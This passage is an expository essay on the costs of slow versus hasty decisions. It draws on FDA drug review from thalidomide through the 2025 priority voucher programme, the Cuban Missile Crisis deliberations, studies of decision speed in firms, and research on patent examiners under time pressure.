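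Despite this memo, Kelsey had not predicted the disaster. She recalled that she and her colleagues were more worried about nerve damage and were not thinking of missing arms or legs. She called their objections theoretical, since they rested on the lack of evidence that the drug was safe. Merrell had already agreed to put warnings about both nerve damage and pregnancy on the label, and with a better application it might well have won approval before the end of 1961. Instead, Murray telephoned on 30 November to say that the German company was withdrawing the drug. Merrell formally withdrew its application in March 1962.

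### Learning from countries that went first

The default approval would have taken effect about 55 weeks before Murray's call. Canada, which licensed the drug, gives a rough idea of the harm this could have caused. In 1962, *Time*'s *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported at least 56 affected babies there. The United States had about ten times as many people, so a similar rate would have meant at least 560 American cases. The number could have been much higher or somewhat lower, depending on how heavily Merrell promoted the drug and how soon it stopped.

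All the decisive information came from countries that had approved thalidomide. Florence's patients were Scottish, and the children whose cases persuaded Lenz and McBride were German and Australian. Waiting had a good chance of revealing the flaw only because so many people elsewhere were taking the drug. If every country had waited as the United States did, without further tests, none would have known more in November 1961 than it had a year before. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, Americans could learn by waiting because other countries were learning by doing, and those countries bore nearly all the harm.

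A test on pregnant animals might have supplied the same information with far less harm. Somers began one after the withdrawal and within five months, by April 1962, had reported limb deformities in newborn rabbits. *The History of Thalidomide* defends animal experiments and emphasizes this result, but it also acknowledges that other researchers found no effect in laboratory animals. In rats, the fetuses usually died and the mother's body reabsorbed them. A test in 1957 could therefore have missed the danger if the company had chosen the wrong species or had not looked closely. Such a test would not have been exotic, though, since a 1954 study of meprobamate, another sedative, had included mating treated rats and examining their young.

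America's delay could also have helped the Germans find the cause. In August 1961 a paediatrician named Weicker had collected details of 20 affected children and found that five of the mothers mentioned Contergan. He dropped the idea because he wrongly believed that Americans were using thalidomide widely without any such epidemic. Kelsey recalled that letters from the German manufacturer gave this impression. Weicker had also written to hospitals in the United States, and the only centre that reported cases was in Cincinnati, where Merrell was based. If he had known that the drug was not on sale in America, the lack of cases there would have counted as evidence against the drug, and he might have identified the cause three months before Lenz did. A country that delays a product gives other countries a comparison group, which researchers on leaded petrol had lost by the 1970s, but the comparison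 is only useful if people know which countries are using the product.

### The American trial tablets

Kelsey's delay blocked sales of thalidomide but not trials, because the law put few limits on how a company could distribute an unapproved drug for testing. While the application was pending, Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant. No company had previously given an experimental drug to more than 200 American doctors or 5,000 patients, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*. The distribution was closer to advance marketing than to research, since Merrell's salesmen told many of the doctors that approval was close and that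 they need not bother much with records.

The FDA knew of only thirty or forty of these doctors. In December 1961, Merrell sent its first warning to a limited group, and it did not write to all of them until early 1962. Even then, it told them there was no "positive proof" against thalidomide, according to a news article preserved by News Sniffer, which tracks changes to online news stories. The FDA asked for the full list in April, after Helen Taussig, a heart specialist who had toured the German clinics, showed Kelsey photographs of the children. On 20 July, nearly eight months after Murray's call, Merrell reported that its recall was complete. During that time, a woman could still have taken leftover tablets early in a pregnancy.

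The official count was 17 affected children. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia attributes all of them to the trials, but Kelsey recalled that about ten cases came from trial tablets and at least seven from tablets the mothers had obtained abroad. Jennifer Vanderbes argued in the book *Wonder Drug* (2023) that the count was too low, and also discusses the case in Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. There are good reasons to agree. Investigators were looking for cases that would support a prosecution and did not try to find every affected child. Many patients never learned that they had taken an experimental drug, and many doctors had no records to check. Kelsey did not claim that the list was complete, and she pointed out that nobody knew how many miscarriages and stillbirths the drug had caused. *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*,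 by a survivors' group, puts the number of doses at five million, twice the figure reported in 1962. Because records are missing, it is hard to say how far the real number of affected children exceeds 17.

### The 1962 Drug Amendments

Senator Estes Kefauver had been trying for years to pass a stricter drug law, and by the summer of 1962 his bill was losing momentum. In July his staff took the thalidomide story to the press, and *The Washington Post* ran a front-page story about Kelsey. Congress passed the Drug Amendments unanimously in October.

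The law ended approval by default, so a drug could not go on sale until the FDA approved it. Companies also had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The effectiveness requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which did help people sleep. The new controls on trials more directly addressed what had gone wrong in America. Under the amendments and the regulations that followed in 1963, companies had to give the FDA their safety evidence before testing a drug on people, name the doctors involved and report alarming side effects immediately. Doctors generally had to get patients' consent before giving them an unapproved drug.

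Under the old law, a drug could go on the market if a reviewer did nothing for 60 days. The new law reversed this default, so a reviewer's inaction would keep dangerous drugs off the market but would also harm patients by delaying drugs they badly needed.

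## Drug review since 1962: the costs of delay and the costs of haste

A drug regulator can approve a drug that does more harm than good, or it can delay or reject one that would have helped. Both errors can kill people, but deaths from a bad approval are much easier to see. An injured patient can usually say which drug she took, but someone who dies while a better drug is under review looks like any other victim of the disease, and the family may never hear that the drug exists.

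Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), describes how this imbalance affected the FDA. Congressional committees often held hearings about approved drugs that had injured people, and one aide told him there was no sense in a hearing that drew no press coverage. The FDA's commissioner said the agency could not find any hearing in its history about a failure to approve a new drug. Officials who wanted to avoid trouble therefore had good reason to delay approval. Drug companies pressed for faster approval, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader told a Senate hearing that industry pressure on the agency was a thousand times greater than pressure from consumer groups.

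The evidence companies had to submit also grew enormously, and some of that growth came before the 1962 amendments. The drug company Parke-Davis sent the FDA 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and 430 pages for one in 1958. It sent 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 pages, in 167 volumes, for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968.

### The drug lag

The pharmacologist William Wardell measured the delay by comparing the United States with Britain. He assumed that the two countries had regulated drugs in fairly similar ways before 1962 and had diverged afterwards. *Introduction of new therapeutic drugs in the United States and Great Britain* (Wardell, 1973) covered 1962 to 1971. Nearly four times as many new drugs became available only in Britain as only in the United States. Of the drugs that reached both countries, about twice as many arrived first in Britain as in the United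 States. This delay, which became known as the drug lag, was especially marked for heart, stomach and lung drugs.

A count of drugs doesn't show whether Americans missed anything worth having, so Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of the missing drugs. He generally concluded that they should have been on sale in America. He also surveyed doctors and found that British doctors thought the drugs were important, while most American doctors had never heard of them and so were unlikely to complain about the delay.

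In *Therapeutic implications of the drug lag*, Wardell (1974) then asked whether Britain had gained or lost by approving drugs more freely. Britain suffered more toxicity from new drugs, as expected in a country that used more of them. But new drugs caused only a very small share of all the harm from medicines, and patients who went without them would often have taken older drugs that also had side effects. He concluded that Britain had gained on balance, although he had little data on benefits. He also pointed out that Britain monitored drugs more rigorously after they went on sale, so its quicker approvals came with a better chance of noticing a mistake.

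Wardell calculated that more than 3,700 Americans may have died from less safe drugs because of the delay in approving nitrazepam, according to Econlib, an economics website. Nitrazepam, a sleeping pill, reached the United States in 1971, five years after Britain. The figure is rough because it depends on how many people would have switched to nitrazepam. Thalidomide was also a sleeping pill, so caution about this type of drug may have saved some people and led to the deaths of others.

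Some of the lag came from the longer trials that the law now required, and some from the FDA itself. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972. Staff told Seidman that one official who could block heart drugs had distrusted everything companies told him and had believed there were already enough drugs on the market. Frances Kelsey had also distrusted a company, but she had specific objections to one application and wrote them down every 60 days. The FDA's managers eventually accepted that heart drugs were lagging and began to remove bottlenecks. By 1974 Wardell was telling Congress that the agency had improved markedly, so at least part of the delay had not protected anyone.

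*The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the United States still lagged behind Britain by an average of 1.9 years. The gap was 2.9 years for cancer drugs and 5.1 years for respiratory drugs.

### Peltzman's estimate and the replies to it

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to calculate what the 1962 amendments had cost consumers. He started with the requirement that companies prove their drugs work, which was meant to stop doctors and patients from wasting money on useless ones. He reasoned that if advertising had been fooling doctors before 1962, they would have prescribed a new drug often at first and less often as they learned that it didn't work as advertised. He estimated demand for new drugs shortly after launch and again four years later, and found little difference. He concluded that there had been little waste for the law to prevent.

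Peltzman then looked for the law's costs. He attributed lower demand for newly launched drugs after 1962 to the law's limits on what companies could tell doctors. The number of new drugs had also fallen sharply. To separate the law's effect from other causes, he modelled how the supply of new drugs had responded to market growth before 1962, and found that the relationship changed after the law. He also argued that the drop in new drugs reduced competition and raised the prices of old ones.

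Seidman gives the resulting annual figures as follows.

| Effect of the 1962 amendments | Estimated value per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | $100 million gain |
| Fewer new drugs and less information | $300–400 million loss |
| Less competition | $50 million loss |
| Net effect | $250–350 million loss |

Peltzman treated safety separately and was more tentative about it. He thought the law had so far neither prevented much harm nor blocked any extraordinary advance. But he suspected Americans would be better off accepting a higher risk of another disaster like thalidomide to get major new treatments sooner.

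The FDA answered Peltzman at Senate hearings in 1973. Its officials said that innovation had begun to decline before 1962, which Peltzman already knew and had tried to allow for, and that the number of truly important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that "important" was a subjective label and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change. One official objected that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Without measuring the law's benefits or costs, the FDA then claimed that the benefits far outweighed the costs.

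The agency also insisted that Americans were not missing any significant drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was close to circular, because the FDA considered a drug known to be safe and effective only if the evidence met its own standards. In 1974 the head of its drugs bureau appeared beside Wardell and withdrew the agency's earlier statements about the lag.

Senator Gaylord Nelson, who chaired the 1973 hearings, repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman said that he was not a pharmacologist and that his estimate depended just as much on drugs that nobody had developed. He did mention two British heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, which some patients with asthma or heart failure could take when they could not tolerate the American alternative. But practolol's maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s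 because they had damaged some patients' eyes, so in that case the American delay had protected people.

A better objection to Peltzman's method is that it assumes doctors find out when a drug doesn't work. Many patients recover anyway, and a doctor who sees only a few dozen of them cannot run a controlled trial. Demand could therefore stay level for four years either because the drug was useful or because nobody had discovered that it was useless. Nelson made a similar point when he cited a drug that doctors prescribed often, although experts thought they should hardly ever use it. The objection weakens Peltzman's estimate of the law's benefits much more than it weakens the evidence that drugs arrived late, for which Wardell's comparison is the better source.

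### Deadlines and the money to meet them

By the end of the 1980s, patients were also pressing the FDA to move faster. People with AIDS were especially well organised, and they made the victims of delay visible in a way that the families of heart patients never had.

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies agreed to pay the FDA a fee for each application, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to finish 90 per cent of its reviews within six months for "priority" drugs, which offered a significant improvement over existing treatments, and within twelve months for the rest. Congress shortened the twelve-month deadline to ten months in 1997. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

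The deadlines created a natural experiment, a change in the world that lets researchers compare outcomes almost as if they had arranged a test. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the agency would approve a drug it had not yet approved, adjusting for the number of FDA staff and for differences between the 50 largest companies.

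Approvals clustered just before the deadlines. For priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and nearly twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before 1992, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth. For ordinary drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month under the original law and in the tenth after Congress moved the deadline. That shift is hard to explain except as an effect of the deadline.

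Carpenter and colleagues then looked at what happened to 337 of the drugs after they went on sale. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at any other time. A black-box warning is the most serious warning the FDA puts on a drug's label.

| Later event | Near-deadline drugs compared with others | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times the odds | 1.2 to 8.7 |
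| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times the odds | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.70 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.54 times the odds | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The intervals and the figure for alerts are calculated from the published coefficients and standard errors. The alerts cover only 247 of the drugs. The interval for withdrawals is very wide because there were so few. The data support the claim that near-deadline drugs had more problems, but how many more is very uncertain.

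### The dispute over the data

An earlier, shorter version of this research caused a public argument after Carpenter and two co-authors published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. The FDA checked the study and found mistakes in the data. Carpenter published a correction that summer, along with his raw data and a 151-page memo. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, he admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" of them itself.

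The original study found severe safety problems in 14 per cent of near-deadline drugs and 3 per cent of the others. The corrected figures were 15 per cent of 88 drugs and 5 per cent of 226, which reduced the ratio between the two rates from almost five to about three. Only about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others had severe problems, so finding a few missing labels can change the ratio noticeably. The 2012 article is more convincing because it covers more years and gives similar results under several statistical methods.

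Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more dangerous. Carpenter and colleagues controlled for the disease, the drug's priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same condition. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) adds that near-deadline drugs were no more likely to be the first of their type. The comparison group included drugs that had missed their deadlines, which were presumably the hardest cases. But reviewers know things about an application that such data omit, and nobody assigned approval dates at random, so the drugs themselves may still explain some of the difference.

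Some evidence suggests how a deadline could cause the harm. Reviewers settle the wording of a drug's label, including its warnings, near the end of the process. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had to rush to finish labels and had too little time to consult outside experts. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved under the deadline system were less likely to have gone before an advisory committee. Once a deadline had passed, the FDA had much less reason to hurry, because the drug could no longer count towards its target.

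The threat to the FDA's reputation probably mattered as much as the threat to its funding. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that investors, analysts and patient groups start to weigh in as a deadline approaches. A missed deadline is public immediately, but a badly written warning may take years to hurt anyone and may never be traced to a rushed review. So the deadlines partly reversed the older incentive to wait, which had usually protected officials.

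### Speed without a last-minute rush

These studies link danger to approval just before the deadline, not to quick review in general. A priority drug that the FDA approved in its fourth month of review belongs to the group with fewer problems, even though its review was shorter than that of a drug approved in its sixth month.

The 1992 law both paid for more reviewers, who could finish the same work sooner, and set deadlines for their reviews. Because these changes came together, the first deadline studies cannot show how many problems would have occurred if Congress had provided only the money. Carpenter recommended relying less on deadlines and spending more on staff.

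The studies also leave open whether the law did more good than harm, because they compare drugs approved at different points under the same law and so miss the benefit that every patient got from shorter reviews. The economist Tomas Philipson and his co-authors tried to include that benefit. They estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth more life-years than even a pessimistic estimate of what patients lost through drugs that companies later withdrew. They converted the estimated economic gain from earlier sales into life-years rather than observing whether patients lived longer, so their result, like Peltzman's, depends on how well sales measure a drug's value.

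The two findings are compatible, because the law could have helped patients overall even if its deadlines caused some avoidable injuries. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the net benefits may have been positive. They also quote an AIDS activist who had campaigned for faster approval and came to regret it. The activist said "We have arrived in hell" because toxic drugs were now reaching patients without rigorous evidence that they worked.

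### When two more months are worth it

Waiting is worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than the benefit people lose in the meantime. Suppose a new drug would save 100 lives a month, and the FDA can either approve it just before the deadline or take two more months. If the FDA waits, 200 people would die whom the drug would have saved.

Suppose that haste explains the whole difference between the 15 per cent and 5 per cent rates in the corrected study. Two more months of review would then lower the chance of a serious problem by 10 percentage points. This assumption favours waiting, since some of the difference probably has other causes. Suppose also that the problem is a side effect that kills 80 people a month until a warning leads vulnerable patients to use another drug.

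If it takes three years to notice the side effect and add the warning, 2,880 people die (80 × 36). Waiting has a 10 per cent chance of preventing these deaths, so it prevents 288 deaths on average, and the FDA should wait. If doctors report the deaths promptly and the warning appears within one year, the side effect kills 960 people. Waiting then prevents only 96 deaths on average, so the FDA should approve the drug on time. Only the correction lag differs between the two cases, which is why Britain's closer monitoring matters so much to Wardell's argument.

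The answer also depends on how much the drug adds. If it closely resembles existing drugs and would save only 10 lives a month, waiting two more months would result in 20 deaths, and waiting is worthwhile in both cases. A vaccine during a pandemic is at the other extreme. *Peltzman Revisited*, a recent paper on his question, concludes that accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

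### Decisions in one to two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which aims to shorten review from the usual ten to twelve months to one to two months for products that serve a national priority. Each voucher applies to one product, and the company cannot sell the voucher.

FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* explains how the agency planned to save the time. Companies send in parts of the application early, and reviewers start on them before the rest arrives. The company and the reviewers also talk more often. The review team then takes its recommendation to a council of senior officials from several fields, who discuss it as cancer specialists meet to discuss a patient. The FDA centre responsible for that type of product makes the final decision.

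Much of this makes review more efficient, because starting early and putting everyone in one room can save time without removing any of the checking. But the programme also sets a far tighter deadline than those in the 1992 law. At an industry conference in Philadelphia, Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. The FDA defends the programme by saying that voucher products must meet the same legal standards for safety and effectiveness as any others, and that review teams still reach their own scientific conclusions. However, the 1992 law did not lower the standards either, and the problem with its deadlines was how reviewers used the final weeks.

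Cutting eight months from the review of the drug that saves 100 lives a month would save 800 people. If a missed side effect would kill 2,880 people, the faster review is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of missing one by more than 28 percentage points (800 ÷ 2,880). For the drug that saves 10 lives a month, the limit is about 3 percentage points. A sensible programme would therefore reserve its fastest reviews for drugs that do a great deal of good each month. Three of the FDA's five criteria roughly fit this aim: public health crises, breakthrough treatments and large unmet medical needs. The other two are lower cost and moving production to the United States. These may be good aims, but where a drug is made doesn't change how urgently patients need it.

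The cost criterion also caused political trouble. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, reports concerns that the FDA was favouring companies that had met President Trump's demands, such as lowering their prices. In April 2026 the president signed an order to speed up psychedelic treatments, and six days later the FDA issued vouchers to three companies, two of them working on psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms. A fast review is valuable, so companies can reasonably ask how the agency decides who gets one. By the summer, industry groups were asking for more openness about the programme and about what would follow the pilot, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

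The FDA awarded 22 vouchers and had approved 12 of the products by November 2026. They include a pill for weight loss, a gene therapy for inherited deafness and a pill that lowers cholesterol. For several drugs, the programme brought approval forward by eight months or more. The first approval came only in December 2025, and serious side effects can take years to detect, so nobody can yet tell whether these drugs will have more safety problems than others.

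The programme may not last long enough to provide a good test. The commissioner who created it, Marty Makary, left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. On 12 November, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme, and one of its sources said applications were no longer moving forward. The health department denied this and said the pilot was continuing while the FDA studied comments from a public hearing in June.

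Nine drugs remain in the programme, and the FDA's career scientists again control how long their reviews take. One of the latest voucher drugs to be approved, a pancreatic cancer treatment called daraxonrasib, never went before the council. Reviewers approved it through the agency's existing procedures for cancer drugs, in about the time they usually take to review a breakthrough treatment.

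## The Cuban Missile Crisis and research on fast and slow decisions

The FDA's deadlines suggest that a rushed ending can spoil a review. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 is a well-known example in favour of a broader claim, that people who take longer generally make better decisions. President John F. Kennedy spent several days deciding how to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Research on companies seems to support the opposite view, since faster firms usually do better. The two conflict less than they seem to, because a decision can take a year and involve very little thinking.

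### From an air strike to a blockade

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed sites that Soviet troops were preparing for medium-range missiles. Officials had decided on 10 September to keep such flights away from western Cuba, and George, in *The Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962*, considers it fortunate that they finally dropped this restriction. Kennedy heard the news on 16 October, and an intelligence official told him the same day that the missiles could be ready to fire within two weeks, according to the transcript in University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. This gave Kennedy a correction window of about two weeks, which would have been shorter if the flight had come later.

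President Kennedy kept the discovery secret and consulted a small group of advisers, later known as ExComm. His brother Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, recalled in *Thirteen Days* (1969) a general feeling at first that an air strike on the missile sites "could be the only course". Robert passed the president a note saying he now knew how Tojo, the Japanese leader, had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. The heads of the armed forces wanted a massive strike without warning.

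By Saturday 20 October the main alternative was a naval blockade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers* describes that day's debate. General Maxwell Taylor, the president's chief military adviser, argued that delay would hurt the United States, because more missiles would become operational each day and the Soviets could hide them. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, replied that an air strike would miss some missiles anyway and kill thousands of Soviet soldiers, and that Moscow would probably retaliate, perhaps somewhere other than Cuba.

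Kennedy chose the blockade that day. On Sunday the general who would have commanded the air strike confirmed that it could be counted on to destroy at most 90 per cent of the missiles, as the Council on Foreign Relations also recounts. Kennedy announced the blockade on Monday evening.

Robert Kennedy later wrote that a decision made in 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes this remark alongside its thought experiment about a century of change in ten years. President Kennedy had made the same point about acting on the first Wednesday, saying "I don't think we would have chosen as prudently as we finally did" (quoted in George).

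### Robert Kennedy's memoir and the White House recordings

Both brothers had reason to praise how they reached their decision, and historians especially distrust Robert Kennedy's memoir. In it, he claimed to have led the supporters of a blockade without wavering. American Diplomacy's *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces his heroic reputation to this account, which appeared after his death and which Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, helped put together.

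President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings, and the recordings contradict his brother Robert on this point. Robert Kennedy's biographer, Arthur Schlesinger, called him "a dove from the start" and quoted his warning on the first day that bombing would kill an awful lot of people. An article on History News Network calls this extremely misleading. In context, Robert Kennedy was arguing that bombing was too weak a response, and raised the possibility of an invasion. Even on 20 October he suggested a blockade followed by an air strike if the missiles stayed.

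He did argue against a surprise attack at some point that week. A review of early books on the crisis in The New York Review of Books notes that accounts besides his own describe him doing so. But those accounts also relied on what participants said.

The recordings undermine Robert Kennedy's claim about himself much more than his claim about time. On the first day the president, too, said they were certainly going to take out the missiles. If ExComm had had to decide that evening, Robert Kennedy's advice would have added to the danger. His later support for a blockade, though conditional, is some evidence that the extra days changed people's minds.

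It is less clear how much new information the advisers gained from the extra days. Nobody in ExComm learned during the crisis that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an invasion. The advisers did learn about more missile sites and got firmer estimates of what an air strike could destroy, but they seem to have gained most from arguing about what the Soviet Union would do next.

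Nobody knows what would have followed an early air strike. Kennedy might have hesitated even under a 24-hour deadline, or the Soviet government might have backed down. The crisis supports the modest conclusion that a few days of argument moved a powerful group away from an option most of them later thought too dangerous.

### When each extra day added danger

The days of private discussion were fairly safe because the Soviet government did not know that the Americans had found the missiles, and the two navies were not yet facing each other at sea. This changed after Kennedy's speech. On 24 October he agreed that American ships could drop warning depth charges to force Soviet submarines to the surface. According to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, news from navy aircraft took hours to reach the White House. Kennedy had ordered the navy to stop Soviet ships without knowing that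 they had already turned back.

Two of the most dangerous incidents happened on 27 October. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down a U-2 without permission from Moscow and killed the pilot. ExComm had agreed to bomb the launch site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy held off. American ships also dropped warning charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Its captain wrongly believed that war had broken out, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, persuaded him not to fire. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

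Suppose each day of open confrontation carried a 1 per cent chance of accidental war. Ten days would carry a risk of almost 10 per cent. Another day of discussion would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk from the final decision by more than one percentage point. That seems likely on the second day, when the advisers have barely considered the alternatives, and much less likely on the tenth. An extra day carried far less risk while the discovery was still secret.

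Taylor's objection also grew stronger over time. If an air strike on 16 October had missed one missile in ten, the surviving missiles would not yet have been ready to fire, but by the end of the month they probably would have been. However, some of the danger came from the blockade rather than from waiting. The navy was hunting submarines because Kennedy had sent it to stop ships, so a quicker decision to blockade Cuba would have started that hunt sooner.

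### Fast decisions in computer companies

Laboratory experiments give some support to the Kennedys' view. *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (2017) says that time pressure often makes decisions worse, and that researchers have paid little attention to how it affects managers at work.

Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, studied eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees. In 1984 and 1985, her research group interviewed every member of each firm's top management and traced one or two major decisions per firm, such as whether to launch a product or form an alliance. She measured the time from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to a commitment to act. She reports averages of 2.8 months at the four fast firms and 14 months at the four slow ones, although the ten decisions she lists average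 2.4 months at the fast firms and 12 at the slow ones. The slow firms took close to the twelve months that large organisations typically take.

Earlier researchers had argued that executives decide quickly by looking at less information and fewer options. Eisenhardt found that fast decision makers used more information and considered more options. Managers at the fast firms tracked orders, cash and inventory daily or weekly, so they already understood the business when a big question came up. The slow teams relied more on forecasts, and one spent about six months predicting technical trends.

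The fast teams also compared several options at once. One firm that needed cash negotiated with several possible partners while preparing bank loans, new venture capital and a sale of shares. When its preferred partner withdrew, it quickly made a deal with its second choice. A slow firm explored a single product for nine months, and when that plan collapsed, it needed another five months to find a replacement.

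Disagreement was common at both fast and slow firms. If the fast teams tried and failed to agree, the chief executive decided, often with the manager most directly concerned. Managers at one slow firm said that waiting for consensus had given everyone a veto.

The slow firms did not necessarily give their decisions more thought. At one of them, the chief executive worked alone on a product for most of a year, and his colleagues rejected it less than a month before the annual meeting. He then chose a different product without consulting them. The decision nominally took twelve months, but the chosen product got less than one month of attention. At another slow firm, the chief executive chose a strategy he had never discussed with his colleagues. These hurried endings resemble the pattern at the FDA, where approvals bunched just before the deadlines.

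The fast firms later did better. All four increased their sales, while one slow firm went bankrupt and another lost 30 per cent of its sales. Eisenhardt calls the evidence "tenuous", since many things affect a company's performance and she relied partly on chief executives' ratings of their own firms. Success might also have made decisions easier, because managers quarrel less when there is plenty of money. But two of the fast firms were losing money at the time, so prosperity cannot fully explain their speed. One slow firm replaced its chief executive with one who made decisions faster and soon became profitable, though he changed other things too.

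### Larger studies of speed and profit

Findings from eight firms in one fast-changing industry are a weak basis for advice to other organizations. In 1991 Judge and Miller compared different business environments and found that firms that considered more options at once made faster decisions in all of them. Faster decisions were associated with better performance only where markets and technology changed quickly. A firm in a stable industry may lose little by taking its time, because the opportunity will still be there.

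In *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, Baum and Wally (2003) collected data from 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000. Using a structural equation model, which estimates several linked relationships at once, they found that faster decisions predicted later growth and profit. Measuring performance after speed makes it less likely that success caused the speed. But the chief executives reported both speed and performance, and those who were proud of their companies may have overstated both.

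Able managers could also account for both fast decisions and good performance. *Personal and Structural Determinants of the Pace of Strategic Decision-Making* (Wally and Baum, 1994), an earlier study of 151 firms, found that chief executives decided faster if they had higher cognitive ability or tolerated more risk. If more able managers both run better companies and decide faster, telling a less able manager to hurry will not help. Risk tolerance creates a different problem, because bold firms may either grow quickly or fail, and failed firms are hard to survey.

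In *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) give the most pessimistic account of speed. They observed one Internet start-up for 19 months, diagrammed how its decisions affected one another, and concluded that a company's past emphasis on speed can create its later need for speed. For example, if a start-up hires fifty people in a hurry, it runs out of cash sooner and has to choose its next investor or product sooner as well. The managers feel that the market is rushing them, although part of the pressure comes from their own earlier choices. One company is too few to show how common this is, but any study that treats a fast-moving environment as something that simply happens to a firm would leave out this mechanism.

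Shepherd (2020) still considered it an open question whether speed helps or harms decision quality. The best summary of the numbers is now *Fast or slow* (Kolev, Dykes and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 127 studies. It found an average effect of 0.21 for the speed of making decisions and 0.22 for the speed of carrying them out. Read as a correlation, 0.21 means that decision speed accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences in performance between firms. The results also varied with the setting and the research method. Pooling studies reduces the effect of chance but cannot remove a bias that most of them share.

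Kownatzki, Walter and colleagues (2013) point out in *Corporate Control and the Speed of Strategic Business Unit Decision Making* that most of this research covers small and medium-sized companies. The research also measures success by growth and profit. General Motors' early commitment to leaded petrol would have looked like an excellent decision on both measures, so these studies provide little evidence about whether speed is good for anyone outside the firm.

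### Patent examiners with less time

Research on patent examiners provides stronger evidence, because the US Patent Office sets how many hours they get to review an application. A patent gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, and examiners should refuse one if the invention is already known or would be obvious to an expert. The law presumes an application is valid, so an examiner who cannot state a good reason to reject it has to grant it, much as the FDA once approved a drug by default if its reviewer raised no objection in time.

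Patent examiners get fewer hours per application each time they move up a grade. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied to 23.4 at the highest. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these cuts to estimate how time pressure affects examiners' decisions. They followed about 9,000 examiners through roughly 1.2 million applications that the patent office had finished processing by July 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so examiners do not start receiving better inventions when they are promoted.

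Comparing each examiner with their own earlier record removes the effect of some examiners being stricter than others. The estimates below also adjust for years of experience.

| Outcome | Change from lowest to highest grade, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Applications granted | +10.3 |
| Share of rejections that cite obviousness | −4.6 |
| Share of cited earlier work that the examiner found | −2.0 |
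| US patents that Europe and Japan also allowed | −7.0 |

Without the adjustment for experience, the grant rate rises by 18.6 points. Showing that an invention is obvious takes a lot of time, because the examiner has to piece together several earlier publications. The other rows suggest that the grant rate rises because hurried examiners do less of this. The last row covers only inventions whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where the rules are similar but the patent offices spend more on each application. The fall in that row suggests that the extra American patents were weaker than average.

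Promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, so Frakes and Wasserman looked for other explanations. Higher pay is unlikely to be the cause, because examiners also get pay rises within a grade without losing time, and their grant rates tend to fall during those years. Weaker supervision is harder to rule out. Examiners gain formal authority to sign off their own work only at the top grades, and grant rates also rise at earlier promotions, but supervisors may informally check promoted examiners less. In a comment to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman also warned that separating the effects of promotion and experience is very hard, especially in the lower grades, where examiners move up quickly.

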